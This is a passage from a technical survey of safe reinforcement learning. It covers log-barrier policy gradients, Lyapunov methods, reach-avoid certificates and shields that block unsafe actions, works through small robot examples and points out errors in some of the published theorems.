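where f_θ may be a table, a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the stairwell, or a neural network. For a continuous command such as a steering angle, the policy can draw from a bell curve cut off at the mechanical limits, with a mean that depends on the state and θ. Unless f_θ is a table, a change to one parameter alters the robot's behaviour on many squares at once. This lets the robot apply experience to squares it has never visited, but it can also raise the risk on squares it has not visited lately.

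### Estimating a gradient without a model

The learner needs to know how the failure probability changes with θ. Taking the logarithm turns the probability of an episode, a product of action and transition probabilities, into a sum, and the unknown transition terms drop out of the derivative because they do not contain θ. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr[\text{success}]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbf 1[\text{success}]\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\Big],$$

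and the learner can estimate this from runs of the current policy.

In state 3 of the five-state example, a policy with one parameter θ could choose action 1 with probability π_θ(1 | 3) = 1/(1+e^(−θ)) and action 2 otherwise. At θ = 0, it chooses each action with probability 0.5. A successful run then contributes +0.5 to the gradient estimate if it used action 1 and −0.5 if it used action 2, while a failed run contributes nothing. Action 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time and action 2 always succeeds, so the average contribution of runs that start in state 3 is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.2. This equals the derivative of the true success probability, 1 − 0.8π_θ(1 | 3), at θ = 0.

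### The log barrier

Ni and Kamgarpour use such gradients to keep every policy within the limit while it improves. Their constraint is F_N(π) ≤ p, with a deadline of N steps, and their policy also receives the extra variable that records whether the run has already failed or arrived. Call the unused allowance u(θ) = p − F_N(π_θ) the *slack*. With costs in place of their rewards, the learner maximises

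$$B_\eta(\theta)=-V(\pi_\theta)+\eta\,\ln u(\theta),\qquad \nabla B_\eta=-\nabla V-\frac{\eta}{u}\,\nabla F_N .$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack u approaches zero, hence the name *log barrier*. Its gradient shows that the barrier works like a penalty of η/u per failure. A fixed penalty cannot single out a policy with a 1 per cent risk, as in the warehouse example. The barrier's penalty rises as the policy nears the limit, so learning can settle at a mixture.

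The size of η determines how far from the limit the policy settles. In the five-state example with N = 3, every run ends in time and F_N equals S. Near the limit of 0.5, extra risk lowers the expected cost by 0.34375 per unit, so the barrier's maximum lies where the slack u satisfies η/u = 0.34375. At η = 0.01, the slack is 0.029 and the expected cost is −0.387, which is 0.01 higher than under the best p-safe policy. At η = 0.1, the policy settles at a failure probability of 0.224, and its expected cost is 0.095 higher than the best p-safe policy's.

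### A step that cannot cross the limit

The barrier alone does not keep the learner safe, because a long step could jump over it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore run the current policy for n episodes before each step and compute two cautious numbers. One is a lower confidence bound on the slack,

$$\underline u=p-\hat F_N-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where F̂_N is the observed share of failures and β the permitted probability of a misleading batch. The other is an upper confidence bound b on how fast the failure probability changes in the direction of the step. With a known bound C on its curvature, they limit the length of the step to

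$$s\le\frac{\underline u}{\sqrt{C\,\underline u}+2b}.$$

Over a step of length s, the failure probability rises by at most bs + Cs²/2. The limit on s keeps this rise to at most u̲/2, so one step uses at most half the slack. A second limit on s keeps the learner from overshooting the barrier's maximum.

Repeated halving could still bring the slack arbitrarily close to zero. The proof rules this out with an assumption, described below, about the slope near the limit. The assumption ensures that the barrier moves the policy away from the limit.

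The batches have to be large when p is small. If p = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and the starting policy never fails, the bound u̲ becomes positive only after about 72,500 episodes. Most of these are needed because the inequality behind the square root ignores the low variance of rare events. An exact binomial bound would need about 1,400.

### What the theorem guarantees

If each batch has on the order of η⁻⁴ ln(1/β) episodes, then after I steps, with probability at least 1 − Iβ, every policy so far has had a slack of at least cη, for some constant c > 0. Setting β = δ/I gives confidence 1 − δ for the whole run. The lemma behind the theorem gives this bound on the slack, but the theorem as printed gives cη as a lower bound on the *success probability*, which would guarantee almost nothing.

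The theorem also shows that, with η = ε, about ε⁻² steps bring the final policy to within roughly ε of the best, apart from an error that depends on the parameterisation. Each step uses ε⁻⁴ episodes, so the total is Õ(ε⁻⁶). Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε = 0.1 means 100 policies with 10,000 episodes each, or a million episodes, and halving ε multiplies that total by 64.

A strict limit rules out ε = 0.1. The theorem requires η to be at most the slack of the starting policy, which cannot exceed p. At p = 0.01, η is therefore at most 0.01, and the number of episodes rises to 10¹². Even at p = 0.1, a million episodes may contain 100,000 failures without breaking the guarantee.

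The constants weaken the bound further. If we use the slope at the best p-safe policy and otherwise favourable values in the five-state example with η = 0.1, the bound on the performance gap needs over 100 billion steps, rather than 100, to fall to about a third of its initial value. The method may be far faster than the bound guarantees, but the paper has no experiments to test this and leaves numerical simulations to future work.

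The number of states appears nowhere in these formulas, and that is the method's great advantage over counting. The following assumptions take its place:

- The learner starts with a policy of known form that meets the limit with some slack. Ni and Kamgarpour note that linear or dynamic programming can check whether such a policy exists, but both need the transition probabilities.
- Small changes in θ cause only small changes in behaviour.
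- Near the limit, some change in θ always lowers the failure probability at no less than a fixed rate.
- Every parameter that matters keeps having a measurable effect on the actions in states the policy visits.
- The formula is rich enough to come close to the best policy. A shortfall here costs performance but not safety.

The assumption about the rate is stronger than it looks, because a softmax policy that almost always takes the same action barely responds to changes in θ. In the five-state example, one of the deterministic policies fails with probability 0.224. If the designer set p to exactly 0.224, the slope would vanish near the limit and the assumption would fail. Confining θ to a bounded region helps, and it also ensures that the fourth assumption holds. But it forces the robot to randomise on every square, whereas the best policy needs to randomise on only one.

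### Earlier attempts at safety in every iteration

Chow and colleagues had already aimed at safe policies throughout training in 2018, by a different route. They turn the limit on the whole episode into a separate limit for each state. Suppose a non-negative function L satisfies L(x₀) ≤ p at the starting state x₀ and

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}P(x,a,y)\,L(y)\Big]\le L(x)$$

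in every ordinary state. Substituting the inequality into itself again and again gives S_π(x) ≤ L(x), so π is p-safe. They call L a *Lyapunov function*, after a tool that control engineers use to prove stability.

To build L, they start from a baseline with risk s₀ and spread the unused allowance evenly over its expected number of steps. Each step may then add (p − s₀)/𝔼[T] to the risk. The learner picks the cheapest actions that respect the inequality, takes the result as its new baseline and repeats. Applied to the five-state example, starting from the policy that always takes action 2, the procedure gives:

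| Update | Probability of action 1 in state 2 | Probability of action 1 in state 3 | Failure probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.309 | 0.292 | −0.262 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.432 | 0.352 | −0.324 |
| Limit | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

Every policy in the table is p-safe and has a lower cost than the one before. Chow and colleagues prove that this holds in general. But the procedure stops before it reaches the optimum of −0.397. It has allotted part of the allowed risk to state 2, where the dangerous action brings little benefit, and once the allowance is used up it cannot move that risk to state 3. Chow and colleagues guarantee optimality only when the baseline is already close to the best policy.

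These calculations use the true transition probabilities. For large problems, Chow and colleagues instead use neural networks to estimate the risk and the remaining length of the episode, and fit another network to the resulting action probabilities. They claim safety during training for this version only if the networks' errors are low. The method has no equivalent of pSRL's margin or the log barrier's confidence bounds, so an underestimated risk is used to compute the policy without correction. The proof also guarantees that each policy is safe only if the previous one was. After one bad update, p − s₀ is negative and there is no allowance left to spread.

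They tested the networks on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, with a limit of one or five expected obstacle steps per run. The learners began with a randomised policy that did not have to be safe. Once a learner found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe, while methods with a Lagrange multiplier were more prone to violations. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the early episodes, which a baseline is supposed to protect. Even the limit of one expected obstacle step allows a collision in every run.

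In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a *critic*, a network that estimates the consequences of a policy, to overestimate the danger of each state. They derive an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration and test the method on navigation, manipulation and locomotion. They describe the constraints as "likely to be satisfied with high probability during training". Deliberately overestimating danger is a sensible response to the weakness in the Lyapunov networks, but it protects the robot only where the added margin exceeds the network's error. A learner that uses counts can compute that error from the number of visits. No comparable formula exists for a neural network in a state unlike its training data, so an operator cannot verify the bound from the training record.

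### Guarantees about the end of training

Most deep methods for reach-avoid tasks do not attempt safety in every iteration. Their theorems describe the value function or policy that training should eventually produce. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, laid much of the groundwork for systems without randomness. The designer supplies two functions: l(x), which is negative inside the target and positive outside it, and g(x), which is positive in unsafe states and negative elsewhere. Signed distances work well. The value

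$$W(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_a W(x_a)\big\}\Big\},$$

where x_a is the state that follows action a, is then negative where the system can reach the target safely. We can call these states the *winning set*.

This equation has the same defect as the recursion for S when a robot waits forever. If the robot can stand still, any number between g(x) and l(x) may solve it, so repeated updates need not lead to the right answer. Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor γ below 1:

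$$W_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\max\{l(x),g(x)\}+\gamma\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_a W_\gamma(x_a)\big\}\Big\}.$$

Taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never moves two values further apart. If two candidate solutions differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after one update. The update is therefore a *contraction*, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. The error halves every 69 updates at γ = 0.99 and every 6,900 updates at γ = 0.9999.

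The discount treats the episode as if it might end at any step with probability 1 − γ, and a run that ends outside the target counts as a failure. Since max{l, g} is never below the second maximum in the formula, W_γ is never below W, so every state with a negative W_γ belongs to the winning set. But many winning states do not have a negative W_γ. On a safe corridor with g = −1 everywhere, l = −1 at the dock and l equal to the distance in squares elsewhere, the robot can win from any square. The discounted value is negative only up to 3 squares from the dock at γ = 0.9, up to 13 at γ = 0.99 and up to about 140 at γ = 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with a negative W_γ grows with γ and, under mild conditions, approaches the full winning set.

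The proof applies to exact values. A table of values converges to them if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including those that lead into U. The theorem about the result of training thus *requires* unsafe entries during training. (The printed learning rule also has a maximum over the next action where the equation has a minimum. Anyone who copies it will train for the worst action.)

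With neural networks, the error is no longer one-sided. Hsu and colleagues compared the network's prediction with what happened when they ran the learned policy. A false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails.

| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
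| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Car pursued by another car | 23.3% | 6.7% |

An under-approximation would have no false successes, but here the rate of false successes is higher than the rate of false failures, which are harmless, in every row of the table. The paper's remedy is to simulate the learned policy before relying on it, and then let the policy override risky actions. This makes the policy a shield and requires an accurate simulator.

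### Reach-avoid probability certificates

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to random transitions and add a cost to minimise. In the notation above, they set l = −M on the target, g = M on unsafe states and g = −M elsewhere, for some M > 0, and define for a policy π

$$W(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[W(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]\big\}\Big\}.$$

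This is a contraction for the same reason. If W(x) is negative, the success probability from x is at least −W(x)/M, which they call a *reach-avoid probability certificate*.

The certificate is loose in two ways. Discounting shrinks it with every move. At γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, the warehouse robot's risk-free long route of 20 moves gets a certificate of 0.98, and a certificate of 0.99 is possible only within ten moves of the target. Failures also count double because they contribute +M instead of zero, so the coin toss in state 3 of the five-state example, which succeeds with probability 0.6, gets a certificate of about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

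To remove the effect of discounting, Pan and colleagues divide the certificate, −W/M, by φ, the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. The quotient is still a lower bound on the success probability when W and φ are exact, although they describe it as no longer certified. This follows from a short calculation that they do not give. The certificate never exceeds the expected value of γ^T with failed runs counted as zero, which equals φ times the success probability. The guarantee is lost in their algorithm, RAPCPO, because it learns both W and φ with networks. If the policy has recently become faster and φ still reflects the old, slower runs, the quotient can be too high.

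In states where the quotient meets the required success probability, RAPCPO's policy update lowers the cost and is designed not to harm safety. In other states, the update only raises the chance of success. Pan and colleagues state that this does not enforce the constraint at every iteration. They prove convergence only to a local optimum of the substitute objective. The proof assumes a finite problem and a policy learning rate that keeps shrinking relative to the critics' rate. In their experiments the two rates start equal and decline together, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

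The experiments used simulators and required a success probability of only 0.5. Three tasks had no randomness, and two had 10 per cent noise on the actions of a hopping robot and a running robot. With equal training, RAPCPO reached the target safely in 78 per cent of runs on a navigation task and 89 per cent on a flight task, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for deterministic systems. On the noisy tasks, RAPCPO succeeded in 94 per cent of runs for the hopper and 80 per cent for the runner. The double counting of failures may help explain why RAPCPO's success rates are so far above 0.5. If every unsuccessful run ends in an unsafe state, a quotient of 0.5 requires a success probability of about 0.75.

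RAPCPO's average costs were also lower than any competitor's. On the hopper they were 43, against 57 for Sauté, the next lowest, and 65 for RC-PPO. Sauté's separate figures for successful and unsuccessful runs imply that over half its runs were unsuccessful, so the cost comparison is fair to RAPCPO. But RAPCPO's failure rate of 6 to 22 per cent at the end of training is far above p = 0.01, and requiring a success probability of 0.8 or more on the hopper sharply raised the cost for little gain. The paper doesn't report how often the policy entered unsafe states during training.

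Some newer methods seek out failures. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to avoid unsafe states under as many starting conditions as possible, such as different speeds and road surfaces. They run extra training episodes under conditions the policy has not yet survived and under those it had solved but now handles less well. The trained policy covers over 50 per cent more of the difficult conditions than the best earlier method. Seeking out crashes in this way is an efficient way to learn in a simulator but would be indefensible on a real road.

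### Counting violations during training

Experiments could show how safe deep methods are while they learn, if researchers recorded it. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes a measure that averages the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit over training, then divides by the limit. For a failure probability with limit p, this would be V⁺(K)/(pK), the total excess from the earlier section as a fraction of the total allowance. If a bound on the total excess grows more slowly than K, the measure must approach zero as K grows.

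P3O, one of the methods tested, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it also had the largest violations on all but one task. On a task with a humanoid robot, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. With a limit of p = 0.05, if no policy stayed below the limit, an excess of that size would mean an average of more than 1,000 failures in 20,000 episodes beyond the 1,000 permitted. Comparing only the final policies would not have shown these violations.

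*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the violations during training and reports the point by which 90 per cent of them had happened. Violations became much rarer in the later stages. Stricter safety specifications led to more violations during exploration, and training took longer when there were more violations. On a task with a four-legged robot, it took twice as long as with the competing methods. The paper does not report violation counts for those methods, so its results cannot show whether its own method learns more safely. The 90 per cent mark has to be read alongside the total number of violations, since ten violations and ten thousand can have the same timing.

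## Shields that block unsafe actions

The methods of the previous section teach a policy to choose fewer dangerous actions. A *shield* leaves the policy as it is and checks each action before the robot executes it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed the idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield depends on the safety requirement, a simplified model of the environment, and the inputs and outputs it observes, but not on how the learner works. It can therefore protect a robot whose policy is an untrained neural network. The main downside, they write, is that the designer needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

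### How a shield works

Before learning starts, the designer uses the model to compute the lowest failure probability that any policy can still achieve after each action:

$$\beta(x,a)=\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}P(x,a,y)\,\beta(y),\qquad \beta(x)=\min_a\beta(x,a).$$

The one-step risk κ would not be enough. A robot driving towards the stairwell too fast to brake may have κ = 0 for several more moves, even though it is certain to fall and its β is already 1.

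At each step, the learner proposes an action a, and the shield compares β(x, a) with a threshold. If the value is at or below the threshold, the robot executes a. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a permitted action, for example the one with the lowest β. Some designs instead hide the blocked actions from the learner so it never proposes them. Either way, the learner observes the costs and improves its policy among the permitted actions. If a state has no permitted action, the shield can only choose the least dangerous action.

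A shield covers only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid task, so the cost function has to favor driving to the dock.

### Absolute and probabilistic shields

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues permits an action only if the safety requirement can still be met with certainty afterwards. Building the shield requires knowing which states each action might lead to, but not the probabilities. The designer marks the unsafe states, then marks every state in which all actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state.

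Alshiekh and colleagues write the requirement in temporal logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a program turns such a formula into a shield. The program separates the variables that the environment sets from those that the system sets, then builds a shield that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The shield might, for instance, replace the learner's command with "turn right".

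In all their experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. This result is plausible where accidents also hurt performance, but it cannot hold where unsafe actions earn more reward, as in the five-state example. An absolute shield also fails on a floor where every command carries a small risk of sliding into the stairwell, because it blocks every command.

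*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) extended shields to probabilities, so that a shield can allow actions that carry some risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that this method gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and may violate safety in practice. Two small calculations show why limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk over an episode.

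### Why a threshold for each action is not a limit on the episode

In the five-state example, action 2 never leads straight into the unsafe state, so β is zero in states 1, 2 and 3. Only the two dangerous choices, action 1 in state 2 and action 1 in state 3, have a positive β(x, a), and for both it is 0.8. With the threshold at the episode limit of p = 0.5, the shield blocks both. The learner can still choose freely in state 1, where action 1 is slightly better, and its best expected cost is

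$$-0.1+0.9\times(-0.12)+0.1\times(-0.1)=-0.218.$$

The shielded policy has a failure probability of zero. The best policy with a failure probability of 0.5 has a cost of −0.397, so the shield loses nearly half of the attainable reward by ruling out a risk that the designer had permitted.

Changing the threshold does not help, because any value below 0.8 blocks both dangerous actions and any value from 0.8 upwards permits both. When both are permitted, the learner takes them every time, for a cost of −0.48 and a failure probability of 0.8. The best policy lies between these extremes because it visits state 3 in only 62.5 per cent of episodes, but a threshold for state 3 does not depend on how often the policy gets there.

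In the warehouse, the error goes the other way. Suppose the robot can always turn off onto dry floor between the three slippery squares of the short route. Driving over one slippery square then has β = 0.01, because the safest continuation is to turn off right after it. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits the move. If the robot instead drives on to the next slippery square, the same calculation permits that move too, and the risk for the whole crossing is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. With a hundred such squares, it would be 63 per cent. The risk accumulates because β is calculated at each step as if the robot will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield then lets it take another risk.

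Dividing the limit by the number of risky steps restores the guarantee. However, the resulting threshold of 0.01/3 blocks the short route entirely, even though a robot that takes it in one episode out of three is p-safe.

### Permissive strategies

A designer can avoid the accumulation by checking the permitted actions together. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) does this for a robot that is given all transition probabilities but not its costs. In one test problem, the robot crosses a grid on which a janitor moves at random. It has the probabilities of the janitor's moves, but learns how much fuel each surface takes only by driving over it.

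They compute a *permissive strategy*, a set of permitted actions for every state, such that any policy that keeps to these sets is p-safe. A solver looks for the sets together with a number w(x) for every ordinary state such that

$$w(x)\ \ge\ \kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}P(x,a,y)\,w(y)\quad\text{for every permitted } a,\qquad w(x_0)\le p.$$

Then w(x) is an upper bound on the failure probability from x, however the learner chooses among the permitted actions, even if it experiments or changes its policy during an episode.

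The sets cannot contain every action that some safe policy uses, because two such actions can be unsafe together. Junges and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.3 on the failure probability and two risky choices in different states. A policy that makes only one of these choices is safe, but a policy that makes both fails with probability 0.36. In the five-state example, action 2 in state 1 is harmless if the robot is careful afterwards, and the dangerous action in state 3 is acceptable if the robot took action 1 in state 1, because it then seldom reaches state 3. Combining action 2 with the dangerous action gives a failure probability of 0.736. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so instead of trying to list all safe policies, Junges and colleagues compute one permissive strategy, let the robot learn the lowest-cost policy within it, then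 exclude that policy and compute another strategy.

In the five-state example, the best policy from these rounds takes actions 1, 2 and 1, with a cost of −0.302 and a failure probability of 0.224. This cost is better than −0.218, but it does not reach −0.397 because permitting two actions means permitting every mixture of them, including the most dangerous one. Junges and colleagues sketch an extension in which the sets contain fixed mixtures, but it needs non-linear constraints and they do not include it in their experiments.

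For the janitor problem, with 625 states and a limit of 0.1, the first round found the optimal fuel consumption of 88.6. In an 823-state model of an exploration robot that must keep in radio contact, energy consumption was 113.3 after the first round and 57.3 after the third, against an optimum of 54.5. The procedure's lower bound could not be used to tell how close these results were to the optimum. It stayed at 0.3 because it ignores safety, and a robot that never uses its radio needs almost no energy.

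### A risk budget in the state

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall enforce the limit for the whole episode without giving up any performance in principle. They add a number q to the state, the *risk budget*, which is the failure probability still allowed from here on. An episode starts with q = p. At each step, the learner chooses how to act and also assigns a budget q_y to every state y it might reach next. The shield accepts the choice if

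$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big[\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}P(x,a,y)\,q_y\Big]\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_y\ge\beta(y)\ \text{for every } y.$$

The first condition is the one Chow and colleagues impose on their Lyapunov function, with q_y in place of L(y). L(y) is fixed for each state until the next update, whereas the learner chooses q_y anew on every visit, so it can give the same square a large budget in one run and none in the next. The second condition ensures that the robot never enters a state with a budget it cannot stay within.

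In the safety proof, the budget is 1 when the robot enters an unsafe state. By the first condition, the budget does not rise on average at any step, so its average when the run ends is at most p. Each failed run contributes 1 to that average and no run contributes a negative amount, so at most a share p of runs can fail.

In the five-state example, these budgets reproduce the best policy:

| State | Budget | Choice | Average budget after the choice |
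|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | action 1 with probability 0.461, otherwise action 2 | 0.469 × 0.16 + 0.531 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.16 | action 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.8 | action 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

State 3 receives a budget above the limit for the episode, and state 2 pays for part of it with a budget far below.

The guarantee holds for every policy that acts through the shield, trained or not, so S(π_k) ≤ p from the first episode. There is no δ, because the learner estimates nothing that bears on safety. The best shielded policy is also as good as any p-safe policy with memory, provided that β is exact. In practice β comes from an iteration, and the usual one starts at zero and approaches β from below. A designer who stops it early would underestimate the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that yield an upper bound with a known error. As the error shrinks,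 the loss in performance disappears if some policy has a risk strictly below p. (Their printed algorithm defines β with a maximum over policies where the text has a minimum. Anyone who copies the maximum gets β = 0.8 for state 1 of the five-state example and concludes that no p-safe policy exists.)

All this assumes the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. Small errors add up over an episode. If the model misplaces 0.0005 of the probability at each of 20 steps, the true failure probability can exceed the limit p by 0.01, which doubles the risk when p = 0.01.

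The safety model can be smaller than the full problem. In one experiment, the learner collected coins in a version of Pacman with one ghost. The remaining coins affect the reward but not the danger, so the safety model omitted them. It still had more than 100,000 states, while the other five tasks had between 81 and 900 states. The learner was PPO, a common policy-gradient method. With the shield, it stayed within the safety limits, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, throughout training on all six tasks. It usually learned a little more slowly than without the shield. On two tasks with a bridge over lava it learned much more slowly, because unshielded PPO went straight through the danger. Two standard methods for constrained problems, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, seemed to learn the constraint but failed to reach good rewards on some tasks.

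The budgets complicate the learner's choice. On a slippery grid, a single command can lead to any of four squares, and the learner has to set a budget for each.

### Shields learned together with the policy

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield has to be learned from data. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at the same time: a *task policy* that pursues the reward and a *backup policy* that only tries to keep the failure probability low. Before the robot executes a proposed action, RECREG estimates the probability that the robot will fail if it takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate for step t is at or below a threshold p_t, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

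The thresholds must add up to at most p. For episodes of T steps, each threshold can be p/T. For episodes without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest thresholds inversely proportional to the square of the step number. At p = 0.01, the permitted risk is 0.006 on the first step, 0.00006 on the tenth and 0.0000006 on the hundredth, so late in an episode the backup policy takes over nearly every decision that carries risk.

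Their first theorem states that the shielded policy is p-safe if the thresholds add up to at most p and the backup policy's own failure probability from the start, s₀, is below p. This is not quite right. The proof counts the risk of the steps on which the task policy acts, but not the risk that the backup policy runs before them. Take p = 0.1, two steps and a threshold of 0.05 for each. Suppose the first move carries a risk of 0.09 whatever the robot does, and the backup policy is perfectly safe afterwards. The shield blocks the first proposal, and the backup policy runs the 0.09 risk itself. On the second step the shield lets through an action with a risk of 0.049. The failure probability is then

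$$0.09+0.91\times0.049\approx0.135.$$

Each accepted action adds at most p_t to the backup policy's risk, so the correct bound is s₀ plus the sum of the thresholds. The theorem holds if this sum is at most p − s₀, the same gap that allows exploration in pSRL.

Because equal thresholds are so strict, Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget. It starts at p, and each step subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation, adjusted for the run having survived. Taken literally, this rule can break the limit by a wide margin. Suppose p is 0.01 and, on each of ten squares, the proposed command has a 0.009 probability of rolling the robot onto a ramp, from which it slides into the stairwell one move later. The immediate risk is zero, so the budget stays at 0.01, the shield accepts all ten commands, and about 8.6 per cent of runs fail. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues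 would require a budget of 1 on the ramp, so after the first such command, runs that stayed off the ramp would have only about 0.001 left.

#### When the protection begins

RECREG has three modes, which differ in what the designer knows. In the exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, and the shield works from the first episode.

In the model-based mode, the learner estimates transition probabilities from counts, and the guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. In the five-state example, the constants in the proof give about 26,700 visits per pair when p = 0.5, the thresholds are p/3, half of each threshold is reserved for estimation error, and δ = 0.01. For the two dangerous actions, that means about 43,000 failures before the guarantee applies. A working shield would prevent these visits, so the condition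 would never be met. pSRL had to enter the unsafe state only about 1,450 times before it could leave its baseline, because it needs data only on the actions its next policy uses.

In the model-free mode, the learner estimates the failure probabilities directly by temporal-difference learning, and the theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many visits. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield "may be wrong at first" and let unsafe actions through. If such an action earns a high reward, the task policy could learn to prefer it. They therefore assign every blocked proposal a value of zero in the task policy's table, so that the policy learns to choose permitted actions instead. This works only if rewards are never negative, as their theorem assumes. One of their test tasks, managing a data buffer, has rewards of 0 and −1, so unless the rewards are shifted, a blocked action has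 a higher value than most permitted ones.

Both learned modes also need a backup policy that meets the limit from the start, even though that policy is still being learned. Only prior knowledge can supply such a policy, as the two-door example showed.

Finally, the check looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, on the assumption that any danger from an action will appear within that time. In a task with a bridge, it looked four steps ahead in episodes of up to 400 steps.

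#### Measured violations

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the learned modes on nine small tasks, with ten training runs each, and tabulated the share of safe episodes among the last 100 of training. In each mode, the average was below the required value on four of the nine. Most of the shortfalls were small, and some depend on which limit applies. For the three tasks on one of the grids, the tables require 99 per cent safe episodes, but the description of the environment gives 97.5. The clearest shortfall came on the largest task, a small Pacman game with 8,124 states and a required safety of 99 per cent:

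| Method | Safe episodes | Reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.91 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.06 |
| CPO | 97.3% | 0.49 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 89.1% | 0.98 |

None of the nine methods met the failure limit on this task. The model-free shield allowed ten times the permitted number of failures at the end of training, when it should work best. The model-based shield came close to the limit by collecting almost no reward. On two easier grids, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit with higher rewards than either learned shield. The tables do not cover the early episodes, when a partly trained shield would do the most harm.

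With known probabilities, RECREG did much better. On the same Pacman game, it was safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995, compared with 99.3 per cent and 0.966 for the risk-budget shield. RECREG earned more on all four tasks compared, although in theory only the risk budget preserves the optimum. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the higher reward to the fact that budgets create a larger set of choices, which is harder to optimise over.

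For large problems, RECREG is combined with DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the environment and simulates runs inside it. On the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut the violation rate from 0.0018 to 0.00025 and slightly raised the score. For another rule, which mostly coincides with playing well, the rate fell only from 0.00053 to 0.00044. The threshold of 0.01 applied at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so these runs had no guarantee for the whole episode.

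### Shields compared with counting

The last column of the table gives the best expected cost that each method can reach in the five-state example at p = 0.5.

| Method | What must be known about safety | Protection begins | Promise | Best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | which transitions are possible | first episode | no unsafe entry | −0.218 |
| Threshold of 0.5 per action | transition probabilities | first episode | none for the whole episode | −0.218 |
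| Permissive strategies | transition probabilities | first episode | every policy p-safe | −0.302 |
| Risk budget | transition probabilities | first episode | every policy p-safe | −0.397 |
| RECREG, learned modes | a backup policy within the limit | after many visits to every action, or only in the limit | p-safe if the thresholds leave room for the backup policy's risk | −0.218 |
| pSRL | a safe action for each state next to U, and T_max | first episode | every policy p-safe with probability at least 1−2δ | −0.397 |

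pSRL follows its baseline for about 16,600 episodes and needs many more to approach −0.397. If the shield has a correct model, a learner with a risk budget can use the whole budget from the start and has only the costs left to learn. But a designer who knows both the transition probabilities and the costs can solve the linear program without any learning. Shields are therefore most useful where the costs are unknown, as with the janitor robot's fuel, or where the full problem is much larger than its dangerous part, as in the Pacman game with its coins.

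A shield requires the very quantities that are unknown in the problem pSRL addresses. For future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a loop that learns a cautious estimate of the safety model, rebuilds the shield from it and improves the policy. Such a shield would have to compute β for the worst transition probabilities in the confidence set. Before the first episode, that set contains every possibility, so β is 1 for every action that the designer has not declared safe. The loop would therefore need a baseline to start from, and the counts would limit how fast its margins could shrink.

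## Training offline and certifying before use

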